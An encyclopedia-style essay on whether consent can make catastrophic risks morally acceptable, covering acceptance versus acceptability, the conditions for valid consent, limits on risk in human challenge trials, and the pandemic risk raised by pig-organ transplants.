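# Whether consent can make catastrophic risks morally acceptable

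## What it means to accept a risk and for a risk to be acceptable

Consent is a way of giving permission. A patient who agrees to an operation allows a surgeon to do what would otherwise be an assault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, over the twentieth century this idea displaced an older medical ethos in which doctors decided and patients trusted them. In the ethics of risk, the question is whether people's agreement to run a risk makes it permissible to expose them to it. This question is hardest for catastrophic risks, such as a pandemic, a ruined climate or human extinction, because the harm is unlikely but enormous and would reach far more people than anyone could ask.

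A risk is accepted if the people exposed to it, or their community, agree to it or put up with it, whereas it is acceptable if taking or imposing it is morally permissible, considering all relevant reasons.

Whether people accept a risk is a separate question from whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose the owner of a chemical plant falsifies its safety figures, and the town's residents, who believe the figures, vote by a large majority to keep the plant open. They have accepted a risk that the owner was wrong to impose on them. In the same town, ambulances drive faster than other traffic, which puts pedestrians in slightly more danger. No pedestrian agreed to this, but the risk is acceptable because the ambulances save many lives and each pedestrian stands to lose little. Acceptable risks that nobody agreed to are common in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics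 of Clinical Research* points out that people expose others to some risk of harm when they drive, flush waste down the drain, exhale or get a dog. Hardly any of them ask for consent first.

### Acceptance and acceptability

The fullest statement of the distinction comes from the ethics of technology, in Taebi's *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (2016). Taebi argued that policymakers who look only at whether the public accepts a technology can overlook what is morally wrong with it, particularly when its risks cross borders or generations. By social acceptance he meant that a community accepts a new technology or at least puts up with it. He defined ethical acceptability as "a reflection on a new technology" that considers the moral questions raised by introducing it. Both definitions reappear in *How to Weigh Values in Value Sensitive Design* (2019), a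 study of smart electricity meters by van de Kaa, Rezaei and colleagues, including Taebi.

Read literally, the second definition describes an activity rather than a property of a technology. The natural correction is to call a technology ethically acceptable if such reflection would support accepting it.

The first definition is very wide, since it counts mere toleration as acceptance. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* (Tang, Wei and Ren, 2026) defines accepting a risk more narrowly, as judging the exposure sufficiently justified to live with, permit or support. Tolerance is weaker, because people may endure a risk without endorsing it. The account of toleration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further, holding that a person can tolerate only what she finds objectionable. A town that tolerates its chemical plant therefore still objects to the plant. Some acceptance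 involves no attitude at all. *Framework for the Analysis of Nanotechnologies’ Impacts and Ethical Acceptability* takes up the analysis of biotechnology by Berne, who describes technology as tending to emerge from "unreflective social acceptance and passivity".

Taebi's wide definition of acceptance is useful for explaining why a project went ahead without protest, since resigned and enthusiastic communities both let it proceed. It is a poor guide to who has given permission, because a resigned community has accepted the risk in Taebi's sense but may not have consented to it.

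Bioethicists use the same distinction, mostly when debating how much risk medical research may impose. One way to set a limit is to compare the research with risks that society already allows. In *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*, Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues (2026) consider whether the riskiest permitted activities, such as smoking, drinking and unprotected sex, could serve as the benchmark for trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They reply, crediting the bioethicist David Resnik, that what is socially acceptable need not be ethical. The comparison can mislead in both directions, because society permits some exploitative contracts and unsafe workplaces that it ought to forbid, and may also forbid things that it ought to allow. As a possible example of the latter, Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues mention the argument that people should in certain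 circumstances be free to donate both kidneys.

One engineering safety standard, which *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026) cites in a discussion of defence systems, defines tolerable risk as risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". This comes close to turning a moral question into a sociological one. Under this definition, a dangerous plant could become tolerable because society's values changed to allow more risk, even if the plant was no safer. *Managing Inherent Risk* also makes clear that society may not accept a system even when it meets its official risk criterion.

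### Consent as the waiver of a claim

Consent is narrower than acceptance because it is something a person does. *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* (Segal and Wendler, 2024) classes consent with promises, commands and contracts as a normative power, which is an ability to change what is permissible. For example, promising to collect someone from the airport makes an optional trip obligatory, and consenting to someone entering one's house turns what would have been a trespass into a visit.

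If A has a claim against B that B not do something, such as enter A's house or expose A to a virus, B owes it to A not to do it. If A waives the claim, B no longer owes this to A and does not wrong A by doing it.

Consent lets A waive only A's own claim. If B's experiment also endangers C, who lives next door, A's consent does not weaken C's claim against B. Nor does it remove other objections to the act, for example that it is a pointless waste of a life. A person also consents to an act under a particular description. A patient who agrees to a cancer examination has not agreed to whatever else the doctor might do while the patient is undressed. Similarly, a resident who agrees to live beside a plant that "occasionally leaks" has not obviously agreed to live beside one that could kill the whole town.

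Why should anyone have such a power? Segal and Wendler find two answers in the literature and decline to choose between them. One appeals to interests. It would be bad for A if B could enter the house at any time, and also bad if B could never enter, even for a birthday party, so A is better off holding the key. The other appeals to autonomy: to treat people as self-governing is to treat them as able to give and release rights. (Whether either answer lets a person consent to any risk, however high, is a matter of dispute in medical research.)

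Bioethicists broadly agree that, to waive a claim, consent must be competent, informed, voluntary and communicated.

- Without competence, the person cannot do the weighing that a waiver is supposed to express. A six-year-old who nods at a description of a drug trial has released nobody from anything, and someone else must decide on the child's behalf.
- Without information, the person waives a claim against something other than what is going to happen. The townspeople in the example agreed to the plant in the falsified documents. That plant does not exist.
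- Without voluntariness, the words come from the person but the decision comes from whoever made the threat.
- Without communication, a person may be perfectly willing, but the willingness stays private. B has no permission to act on, and guessing correctly does not supply it.

Philosophers disagree about whether the information condition always requires actual understanding. Suppose a doctor explains a treatment simply and well, and the patient does not bother to listen. Some think that a fair opportunity to understand is enough. Others reply that a researcher who notices that a volunteer has missed a serious risk should explain it again or recruit someone else. This disagreement matters a great deal for risks to a whole population, because publishing a safety report on a website gives everyone an opportunity to understand the risk, but almost no one comes to understand it that way.

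Consent must be informed to waive a person's claim against interference, but a refusal need not be informed to leave that claim in place, because the claim holds until it is waived. A patient who turns down a safe and useful operation because of a simple factual mistake has not made an informed decision, yet medical practice still forbids forcing the operation on him.

### Actual, tacit, hypothetical and collective consent

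The consent discussed so far has been actual and express, meaning that someone says yes or signs a form. Much of the argument about large risks relies on looser kinds of consent.

Tacit consent is consent that a person gives by conduct, for example by staying in a town after learning about its plant. It can be real consent only if the person understood the situation and had a tolerable way to refuse. *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, 1994) describes two people who live near the gate of a plant. One is a middle-aged worker who lives there because the housing is cheap and the commute is short. The other is a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant set up next door. Both stay, but only the worker has done anything that resembles agreeing.

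Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give under stated conditions, such as full information and clear thinking. The idea comes partly from Kant, who tied respect for persons to treating them in ways they could rationally agree to, whether or not they had. Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies decisions about risk, arrives at a similar idea for practical reasons. He holds that a technology's risk is socially acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society, but he admits that asking everyone is impossible, because some pollutants reach every person on the planet and finding out what a person really thinks of a trade-off takes a long interview. At most, researchers can collect general guidance about which trade-offs most people would accept if they understood them.

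This may be a good way to judge a technology, but hypothetical consent does not waive anyone's rights, because nobody has actually consented. It is an argument that people have reason to agree, and it is only as strong as those reasons.

Collective consent is permission given for a group by a vote, a representative or a public body, and it binds those who disagree. If a town votes sixty to forty for a plant, at most the sixty per cent who voted for it have waived their claims. If the vote also binds the other forty per cent, its authority over them must come from something other than their agreement to this particular risk. A group can also reject a risk that individuals have accepted. Under one approach that Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues describe, a community that finds a trial too risky can stop it even though the volunteers are willing.

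### Two separate claims about consent

The question of whether consent makes a risk acceptable conflates two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that consent is necessary, meaning that it is permissible to expose people to a risk only if they have consented. The second is that consent is sufficient, meaning that it is permissible to expose people to a risk if they have validly consented.

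The ambulances are a counterexample to the necessity claim. The falsified vote is weaker evidence against the sufficiency claim than it seems. It shows that acceptance does not suffice, but valid consent still might, because the residents lacked the information that valid consent requires. Refuting the sufficiency claim takes a harder case, in which well-informed and willing people agree and the act is still wrong because of what it does to them or to somebody else.

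The main moral theories differ on whether consent is necessary to make a risk acceptable and whether it is sufficient. On a simple version of libertarianism, it is both, because a person's body is her own. Others need her permission to endanger it, and once she has given it, nobody else has grounds to interfere. Consequentialists think consent is neither necessary nor sufficient, because what matters is whether the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms, and consent counts only for the good it does. Contractualists ask whether anyone exposed to the risk could reasonably reject a principle that permits it. On their view, consent weakens a person's objection, but it isn't always required or always enough.

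If a risk were acceptable only when everyone exposed to it had consented, ambulances could not be driven, because they endanger people who have not agreed to the risk. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) lists informed consent as one of nine rival criteria for acceptable risk, and notes Sven Ove Hansson's warning that requiring everyone's consent to collective risks would produce a "society of stalemates". *Exploring the ethics of tuberculosis human challenge models* reports that neither the simple libertarian test, which treats consent as sufficient, nor the simple consequentialist test has wide support in research ethics, and that standard practice follows neither.

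### Rare harms and enormous ones

All of this would apply to a risk of a broken leg. Catastrophic risks add a complication that a little arithmetic brings out.

Van de Poel uses "risk" for the probability of a harm, but engineers often multiply that probability by the harm's severity, or how bad it would be, to get an expected loss. Suppose a town of 100,000 people must choose between two plants.

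| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident in a year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Deaths in an accident | 1 | 100,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Each resident's chance of dying in a year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance of at least one accident in 50 years | 99.5% | 0.005% |

Plant B carries a tail risk, which is a low-probability outcome far more harmful than the usual ones. The usual outcome for plant B is fifty uneventful years. This risk is also catastrophic because the loss would be on the scale of a whole society.

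The two plants have the same expected deaths and pose the same danger to each resident. A person who thinks only about her own safety, and who is willing to run a one-in-a-million risk each year, has no reason to prefer plant A to plant B. Regulators who cap individual risk would also treat the plants alike. (Fischhoff's example of such a cap is a one-in-a-million chance of death for someone who lives at the plant's boundary for seventy years.) Yet an accident at plant A would leave one family grieving in a functioning town, while an accident at plant B would destroy the town. If that difference matters morally, it isn't covered by the consent of 100,000 residents who each accept only their own risk of death.

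### Acceptance as evidence

A survey finding that people accept a risk may be evidence that the risk is acceptable, but does not entail this.

Van de Poel defends a coherentist approach to acceptable risk. It relies on reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls, in which a person adjusts her judgments about cases, her moral principles and her beliefs about the world until they fit together. Taebi recommends the same method for connecting acceptance with acceptability. On this kind of view, the public's reactions are among the judgments to be considered, and when they conflict with a principle that seems sound, either can count against the other.

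In the Netherlands, for example, the government planned a mandatory roll-out of smart meters, but households objected on grounds of privacy, and the dispute delayed the meters by several years. Their objection was evidence of a moral defect in the plan. Research on risk perception provides similar evidence on a larger scale. Since at least the 1980s, psychologists have found that people's willingness to accept a risk depends on whether it is voluntary, who gets the benefits, how bad the worst outcome is and how familiar the danger feels. Van de Poel regards voluntariness and distribution as legitimate ethical concerns, but thinks a preference for familiar dangers may simply be irrational.

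When the public is badly informed, its choices are weaker evidence of what risks are acceptable. In the town with the falsified figures, the vote still shows that residents value the jobs enough to put up with the danger described in the documents. It shows almost nothing about whether they, or anyone else, should put up with the actual plant. The coherentist can still use the vote as evidence by adjusting its weight according to what people knew. But somebody has to work out what they knew, and how far it was from the truth, before the vote can count for much.

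That discount is steep for tail risks for two reasons. The first is that people learn very little about these risks from experience. Fifty years without a catastrophe are almost certain at plant B, but they are also 95 per cent likely at a plant whose annual chance of killing everyone is one in a thousand. Residents who have grown comfortable with their plant over half a century therefore have almost no evidence about which of the two they live beside.

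The other is trust. Tang and colleagues report that people without technical knowledge use their confidence in those who manage a hazard as a cue to whether it is manageable. Public acceptance therefore reflects some of the managers' knowledge when that confidence is deserved, but otherwise it mostly reflects their reputation. The owner of the chemical plant, for example, had an excellent reputation. Accidents can also shift opinion quickly, as they did with nuclear power in Germany. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* uses that case as its example of a social consensus that parliamentary majorities first settled and later reversed. Such a reversal might come from learning or from alarm, and we can't tell which from the change in opinion alone.

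Acceptability could be defined as acceptance under ideal conditions of reasoning, an option that van de Kaa and colleagues mention but do not adopt. This definition rules out acceptance based on ignorance, but it also replaces the public's actual consent with hypothetical consent. Working out what ideal reasoners would accept does not establish what any actual town has agreed to.

Better information would not be enough to make an accepted risk acceptable either. Moesker and Pesch (2025), in *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems*, examined three projects that turned waste water into drinking water and concluded that even an ideal process of public participation would not ensure ethical acceptability. They argue that if organisers define the problem so narrowly that one solution looks inevitable, participants can deliberate carefully and still never compare it with the alternatives.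 The residents of the imaginary town could understand accurate figures and vote freely on whether to keep the plant, without having considered whether it needed to store enough gas to kill them all.

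## Infection trials in volunteers: how much risk a person can agree to

In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers with a disease, usually to test a vaccine or study how the infection develops. Researchers running an ordinary vaccine trial have to wait for participants to catch the disease by chance, so they need far more people and more time.

Few dangerous activities suit consent as well as infection trials. The volunteers are competent adults, the researchers can usually tell them how dangerous the infection is, and quarantine confines most of the danger to those who consented, although some trials also put bystanders at risk. If consent can ever be enough to make a grave risk permissible, it should be enough here. Healthy volunteers usually gain nothing medically, so nearly all of their risk is net risk, meaning risk that is not outweighed by any possible benefit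 to them.

Challenge trials have a good safety record. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues cite a review of 276 trials, run between 1980 and 2021 with more than 15,000 participants. The reviewers found 24 serious adverse events and no reports of death or permanent damage. The trials probably caused fewer than 24 of these events, because the reviewers counted them regardless of cause. Most of the harm was limited to a short hospital stay.

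But the trials could have carried some risk of death even though none of the 15,000 people died. If the average risk had been 1 in 5,000, there would still have been about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no deaths. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* also mentions that some complications may have gone unpublished. And committees have mostly approved trials with diseases that doctors can treat or that seldom do lasting harm to healthy young adults, so the record is a poor guide to the risks of a trial with a deadlier disease.

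### Yellow fever and COVID-19

Doctors have run much more dangerous experiments. At the turn of the twentieth century, the American army doctor Walter Reed went to Cuba to find out how yellow fever spread. According to Miller and Joffe's *Limits to research risks*, the disease had no treatment beyond supportive care, and estimates of its death rate ran from 10 to 60 per cent. Reed's team exposed some volunteers to mosquitoes and injected others with blood from infected patients. Several of the 33 volunteers, who included members of the team, fell ill, and one of the researchers died. Miller and Joffe suggest that such risks might be acceptable today in a public health emergency. They add that volunteers living in Cuba might have caught yellow fever anyway, so only the risk added by the experiment needs to be justified.

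Reed's work influenced the Nuremberg Code, which American judges issued in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. The Code rules out experiments where there is prior reason to expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects". A researcher who infects herself is as well informed as any volunteer could be, and her willingness is good evidence that she thinks the risk is worth taking. But her consent waives only her own claim not to be harmed, and her taking part does not make the experiment any safer for other subjects.

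The question became urgent again in 2020, when scientists proposed infecting volunteers with the virus that causes COVID-19. In *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies*, Bull, Jamrozik and colleagues (2020) put the risk of death for infected adults under thirty at between 0.007 and 0.03 per cent, or roughly 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 3,300. Researchers could hope to lower this risk by screening volunteers and monitoring them closely. According to Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues, the charity 1Day Sooner estimated the risk for healthy participants in 2021 at about 1 in 10,000, and by 2025, when infection had become far less lethal, Eyal and Wendler put it at 1 in 537,634. Nobody could have given volunteers that last figure in 2020, or told them much about the long-term effects of infection. They could agree to a risk of uncertain size, which is harder to understand than a known risk of 1 in 10,000.

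Some opponents held that researchers should not infect anyone unless a safe and effective treatment was available. Bull and colleagues doubt that this is the right test. Influenza challenge trials go ahead without any drug that reliably rescues severely ill patients. Even dexamethasone prevented only about one death for every eight people treated for severe COVID-19. Bull and colleagues see treatment as one way of reducing risk, and would judge a trial by the risk that remains after researchers have taken every reasonable precaution.

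Other opponents worried less about the volunteers than about the public. An advisory group to the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that one highly publicised injury could undermine the trust that vaccination depends on. Eyal (2022), in *Research ethics and public trust in vaccines*, found hardly any evidence for such warnings. In a survey of 5,920 people in eight countries and territories, 75 per cent preferred that scientists conduct challenge trials. The United States rejected these trials, but Britain later ran some, and public confidence in vaccines survived. Eyal also pointed out that a field trial gives an experimental vaccine to hundreds of times more people than a challenge trial does, so the feared accident may be more likely in a field trial. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because no volunteer had yet been seriously harmed when people answered it. Eyal concedes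 that a terrible accident might change their minds.

### A limit inside consent

Segal and Wendler think public trust is the wrong reason for limiting risk, even if the warnings about it are correct. They start by noting that most research regulations set no limit on the net risk a consenting adult may run, yet most review committees treat some risks as too high. What could justify those limits?

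Segal and Wendler's main example is a study that enrols ten competent adults and gives each a 50 per cent chance of dying. It has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding something that would slightly improve the treatment of a common illness. If enough people have the illness, the expected benefits can be greater than the expected harms. For example, if each volunteer who dies loses fifty years of life, the expected loss is 250 years in total. If success would give 100 million patients ten extra days of life each, the expected gain is about 274 years. They think the study would still be wrong, mainly because of what it does to the volunteers.

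An appeal to public trust does not capture this, because it makes the wrongness of the study depend on whether enough people hear about it and react badly. The same study might be acceptable if the researchers kept it secret or ran it while a war distracted the public. A committee also can't use the appeal to decide how much risk is too much, since nobody knows how much risk would make the public lose trust. Segal and Wendler find a different gap in comparing research with other dangerous ways of helping people, such as fighting fires or donating a kidney. The comparison ensures that society doesn't treat research volunteers worse than firefighters, but it doesn't explain why the firefighters' risks are acceptable.

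They propose that the limit on risk comes from a limit on what consent can make permissible. A person cannot make it permissible for others to enslave her by agreeing to it. They argue that she also cannot make it permissible for someone else to play Russian roulette with her. In that case, the other person points a revolver at her head and pulls the trigger, with a one in six chance of killing her. On their view, this wrongs her however clearly she consents.

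They offer two explanations, which match the two accounts of why people have the power of consent. The Interest Principle is that consent cannot make an action permissible if we are better off without the power to consent to it. If people could consent to anything, some would make disastrous mistakes, and very few would gain from being able to consent to slavery or Russian roulette. We are therefore better off with a narrower power. By the same reasoning, the power does not extend to a 50 per cent risk of death for the benefit of others, because the harm people would suffer outweighs the value of controlling whether they run the risk.

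The Interest Principle applies to the power to consent as a whole, and having that power can be in our interests even if it sometimes lets us choose badly. Segal and Wendler reject the view that people can consent only to what is good for them. Under that view, no one could consent to even a small sacrifice for others, such as joining a low-risk trial. People's consent would also be invalid whenever they struck a bad bargain, and good judges of their own interests would have a wider power to consent than poor ones.

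According to the Respect Principle, consent cannot make an action permissible if treating people as able to consent to it would be disrespectful to them. Segal and Wendler argue that letting people decide is not always more respectful, because control over one's life is an important interest but not the only one. Someone who tortures a willing victim, they say, fails to take the victim's other interests seriously. They allow that this depends on circumstances. Skydivers and rock climbers may find something in danger that no safer activity would give them, but people who want to help others can usually find a safer way than a trial that might kill them.

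Segal and Wendler illustrate the principles with kidney biopsies taken for research. Estimates of the risk of death from a biopsy range from 0.0125 to 0.3 per cent, compared with about 0.03 to 0.06 per cent for donating a kidney. They conclude that anyone who thinks people can consent to donating a kidney should think they can also consent to a research biopsy.

The figures don't fully support this, because at the top of its range a biopsy is five times as dangerous as the highest estimate for donation. Segal and Wendler note, however, that the biopsy figures come from people with kidney disease and that the risk could be lower for healthy volunteers. Their method is also awkward, since they fault comparisons with organ donation for not explaining why donation is acceptable, then use one to settle their own example. They argue that people have a strong interest in being able to make sacrifices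 for others, but this doesn't establish how large those sacrifices may be. They accept that moral theory cannot choose between a limit of 1 in 8,000 and one of 1 in 10,000, which is reasonable. But a 50 per cent risk is more than a hundred times a 0.3 per cent risk, and neither principle determines where between them consent stops being enough to make a risk acceptable.

### The case against a fixed limit

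Steel (2019), in *Risks, Benefits, and Taking Participants' Values Seriously*, argues that because research is hard to understand, reviewers should protect volunteers from joining trials that make no sense given what they care about. It is not the reviewers' job to correct what volunteers care about. Steel's example is research on a cure for HIV. Existing drugs control the virus well, so a risky cure trial offers participants little medical benefit, but a person who cares above all about finding a cure may have good reason to join.

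In *Reconceptualising risk–benefit analyses*, Steel proposes that the committee demand special safeguards for a very risky trial. Researchers could recruit from especially committed groups, discuss each volunteer's values with her and test her understanding. The committee should reject the trial as too risky only if no such safeguards would work. Steel concludes that researchers do not mistreat volunteers simply by exposing them to risk, however great. He limits this claim to competent adults and sets aside risks to third parties.

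Other opponents of a limit have different reasons. Segal and Wendler cite the bioethicist David Shaw for the libertarian view that a ban violates people's right to decide what to do with their bodies. The blog post *'Risky Research' Redux* (2021) argues that respect for people's choices about their own lives and the promotion of the overall good both favour going ahead when an informed volunteer agrees to a trial whose social value outweighs its risks. Eyal, in *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics*, argues that trials with significant risks could be justified in a catastrophic pandemic if they could help avert the catastrophe.

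These writers disagree about whether consent is enough to make a risky trial permissible. On the libertarian view it is, and Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues observe that a consistent libertarian would also stop committees from weighing a trial's risks against its benefits. Eyal and the blog post set no upper limit on the risk a volunteer can agree to, but they require benefits that justify it, so a worthless trial is impermissible even if well-informed volunteers consent.

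Part of the dispute is about how often volunteers misjudge the risks and whether anyone can catch these mistakes. Interviews for *'Well, It's the Risk of the Unknown… Right?'*, a study of attitudes to HIV cure research, included twelve people living with HIV, three of whom would set no upper limit on the risk. Their answer might reflect the considered altruism that Steel has in mind, but some of those interviewed thought the research carried no risks, and one saw only benefits. *Healthy volunteers' perceptions of risk in US Phase I clinical trials* covers 178 people who took part in early drug trials. When they rated their own risk differently from that of trials in general, they typically rated it lower.

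Both studies support Segal and Wendler's premise that people can misjudge risk, but they don't show that a cap is the best remedy. A comprehension test would catch a volunteer who thinks a dangerous trial is harmless, though it would probably miss one who can recite the average risk but privately believes it doesn't apply to her. Accepting a bad bet also isn't necessarily a mistake. Buchak argues in *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximising gambles can be rational and beneficial* that a rational person need not always choose the option with the best probability-weighted average outcome.

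Steel's safeguards are a problem for the Interest Principle. Segal and Wendler compare a world where people can consent to anything with one where they cannot, and count the mistakes people would make in the first. If committees could screen out most of the mistaken volunteers, an unlimited power to consent would do much less damage. Segal and Wendler also admit that there may be a few people whom severe research risks would not disrespect, given their values and alternatives. They would keep the limit anyway, because removing it would allow researchers to treat many others disrespectfully. That is a sensible reason for a regulation, but it restricts those few people in order to protect others, not because of a limit in their own consent.

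Miller and Joffe have another explanation of why very risky trials seem wrong. (Segal and Wendler cite them in support of a limit on risk, but Miller and Joffe argue against any limit fixed in advance.) They imagine a healthy person who gives a kidney to a laboratory that will use it to study how to keep organs alive outside the body, then throw it away. The operation is as dangerous as an ordinary donation and the donor is just as willing, yet a committee would hesitate to allow it. Miller and Joffe think this is because a transplant will very probably help a particular patient, whereas any single experiment may produce nothing useful. A limit on how much risk a person can consent to cannot explain the difference, because the risk is the same in both cases.

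Russian roulette is a similarly flawed example, because it is pointless as well as dangerous. *Risk, Double Effect, and the Social Benefit Requirement* defends the view that a risky study or job needs some social value beyond satisfying ordinary preferences, such as the preference for money. On that view, playing roulette with a willing person would be wrong even at much lower odds of death. To isolate the effect of the risk, we should keep the one-in-six chance of death and change the purpose. If a mother agrees to an operation that has a one-in-six chance of killing her and will save her child, it is much harder to believe that the surgeon wrongs her. Segal and Wendler could reply that she, like the rock climber, gains something she cannot get more safely.

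A pandemic raises a problem for the view that consent has no force above a certain level of risk. Suppose a new virus is killing millions of people, and the only route to a vaccine is a trial with a 10 per cent risk of death. Ten people understand this and volunteer. If a 10 per cent risk is above the limit, their consent waives nothing, and they have the same claim against the researchers as ten people forced to take part. Almost nobody would regard the two trials as equally wrong. One could say instead that the volunteers' consent weakens their claim without removing it, but then consent still has some effect above the supposed limit.

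The study with a 50 per cent death rate is also a problem for opponents of a limit. If informed consent and a net benefit are enough, the study is permissible, since its expected benefit of 274 years of life exceeds its expected harm of 250. The natural remedy is to require that benefits exceed harms by a margin that grows with the risk, which seems better than either a fixed ceiling or a requirement that benefits merely exceed harms. Consent alone would then justify less as the danger rose, but it wouldn't become worthless at some particular percentage.

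### Three ways to set a threshold

Committees still have to decide which trials to approve. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues describe three approaches, which a committee can combine. It can keep research consistent with other activities that society permits, consult the community, or weigh each trial's risks against its benefits without setting a threshold.

The consistency approach needs figures for comparison. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues collect several, which are easier to compare per 100,000.

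| Activity | Deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| An ordinary car ride | up to 0.3 |
| A year on British roads | 2.5 |
| A fire incident, for firefighters | 3.4 |
| COVID-19 challenge trial (2021 estimate) | 10 |
| A year in the United States military | 37.6 |
| Living organ donation | 30 to 500 |
| A lifetime of car travel in the United States | about 1,050 |

Resnik compared research with risks in medicine, work and daily life, and proposed that healthy volunteers should face no more than a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, such as death or permanent disability. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues find it rather unclear how Resnik derived this limit. A 1 per cent risk is close to an American's lifetime odds of dying in a car crash, but thousands of times the risk of a single ride. They suggest that lifetime figures may be the fairer comparison, because a volunteer is likely to join a risky trial only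 once. This seems too generous, because a lifetime of driving brings decades of travel in return for the risk, and a trial that lasts a few weeks is no safer if the volunteer never joins another.

*Towards identifying an upper limit of risk* defends both an upper limit and the use of comparisons to find it, but acknowledges that the usual examples bring more certain benefits than research does, and more social esteem for risk-takers. Such comparisons can also be hard to apply. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues consider a dengue trial with a 0.02 per cent chance of a serious adverse event and no guaranteed rescue treatment. They think the consistency approach would probably count against the trial because its risk is borderline. But 0.02 per cent is below the death rate for organ donation and about a tenth of their ceiling for serious events in past challenge trials. If there is a good objection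 to the trial, it has more to do with the lack of guaranteed rescue treatment than with these comparisons.

Consulting the community avoids relying on the instincts of a few researchers or committee members, but it matters who answers. Grimwade and colleagues asked experts on challenge trials and members of the British public how far they agreed, on a scale from 0 to 6, that people should be allowed to join various hypothetical trials. The experts were more willing to allow participation at every level of risk. They may understand the safeguards better, but some of them also have a professional interest in running trials. The public's answers implied that people should be paid more for taking greater risks, but gave no clear upper limit on risk. Both groups were judging what other people should be free to do, so their answers are evidence about which risks are acceptable, but nobody waived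 a claim by giving them.

Regulations around the world usually set no upper limit on risk, according to Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues. The Nuremberg Code is one exception, and there are others. Under international guidelines from 2016, some risks are unjustifiable even with valid consent and great social value. WHO guidance from 2021 excludes studies that pose serious or irreversible harm, whatever their benefits.

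Williams and colleagues show how a committee could have no ceiling and still be strict. They require expected benefits to the population to exceed expected harm to participants by a ratio that depends on the risk. For a low-risk study the ratio is 1:1, and for a medium-risk study it is 100:1. For a high-risk study it is 1,000:1 if the risk is below 1 per cent, and above that it is

1,000 × *x*² : 1,

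where *x* is the risk divided by 1 per cent. At a 10 per cent risk of death, *x* is 10 and the ratio is 100,000:1. At 50 per cent it is 2,500,000:1. Segal and Wendler's study has five expected deaths, so it would need to save 12.5 million lives in expectation, and it comes nowhere near. Williams and colleagues offer these numbers as a starting point for discussion, and nothing in the argument favours a square over some other steep curve. But their rule gives the intuitively right answer about that study without denying that people can consent to high risks.

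### The risk to one volunteer and the risk to a hundred

Suppose a trial infects 100 volunteers, each with the same independent risk of death *p*. The expected number of deaths is 100*p*, and the chance of at least one death is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The last row of the table applies the rule from Williams and colleagues, counting only deaths as harm.

| Each volunteer's risk of death | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
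|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one death | 1.0% | 63.4% | 99.997% |
| Expected lives the trial must save | 10 at most | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

When the risk rises tenfold, from 1 to 10 per cent, the required benefit rises a thousandfold, because expected deaths also rise tenfold and the rule requires a hundred times as much benefit for each death.

The middle column is also roughly what Resnik's standard would allow if every serious harm were a death. A volunteer in that trial has a 99 per cent chance of surviving and might reasonably think the risk worth taking. But the researchers will more likely than not kill somebody. Each volunteer has waived her own claim, yet if the 63 per cent chance of a death is a reason against the trial, nobody's consent addresses it, just as the residents' acceptance of their own small risks did not address the possible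 destruction of their town.

Eyal argues that this combined risk matters in its own right and can be a reason to choose the trial that looks more dangerous. Suppose a field trial of the same vaccine would need 30,000 participants, each with a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying because of the trial. The chance of at least one death would be about 26 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a challenge trial with 100 volunteers at 1 in 10,000. A participant who cares only about her own safety should prefer the field trial, where her risk is a tenth as large, but a committee that wants the fewest deaths should prefer the challenge trial. Since the participants in either trial would have consented, the committee cannot use their consent to decide which trial to approve.

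## Pig organ transplants: one patient's consent and a pandemic risk to others

Xenotransplantation, the transplanting of living cells, tissues or organs from one species into another, could harm people outside the hospital. A patient who receives a pig's kidney would carry any virus in it home. Researchers who infect volunteers can quarantine them until they recover, but surgeons can't do this with transplant patients, because the point of the operation is to let them go home.

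Surgeons want to transplant pig organs because human organs are scarce. *Molly Falco marks one year off dialysis with a gene-edited pig kidney* (Kroll, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney, while surgeons transplant fewer than 30,000 a year. About 550,000 people are on dialysis. On 22 November 2026 Molly Falco, a 58-year-old from New Hampshire, became the first person to live a full year off dialysis with a pig's kidney. A patient in her position can compare dialysis with an experimental organ and decide which risks to take, but she cannot decide for other people whether her kidney is worth exposing them to the risk of a new disease.

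### How one transplant could start an epidemic

Pigs carry porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs), which belong to the same family as HIV and whose genetic code is part of the pig's DNA. Every pig inherits them, so breeders can't get rid of them by raising animals in clean isolation, as they can with many ordinary infections. Cheng (2015), in *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion*, traces the controversy to March 1997, when the virologist Clive Patience and his colleagues showed that two strains of PERV could infect human cells in the laboratory.

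Several more things would have to happen before an epidemic began. The transplant puts pig cells inside the body, past the skin and gut that usually keep animal viruses out. The drugs that stop the patient's immune system from destroying the kidney also weaken her defences against infection. A pig virus then has months or years to mutate into a form that grows well in human cells. If this form can also pass from person to person, it may spread to the patient's family and then to people she has never met. Sparrow (2009), in *Xenotransplantation, Consent and International Justice*, describes the worst case as a pandemic like AIDS or worse, with millions of deaths, though he thinks the chance is probably very small.

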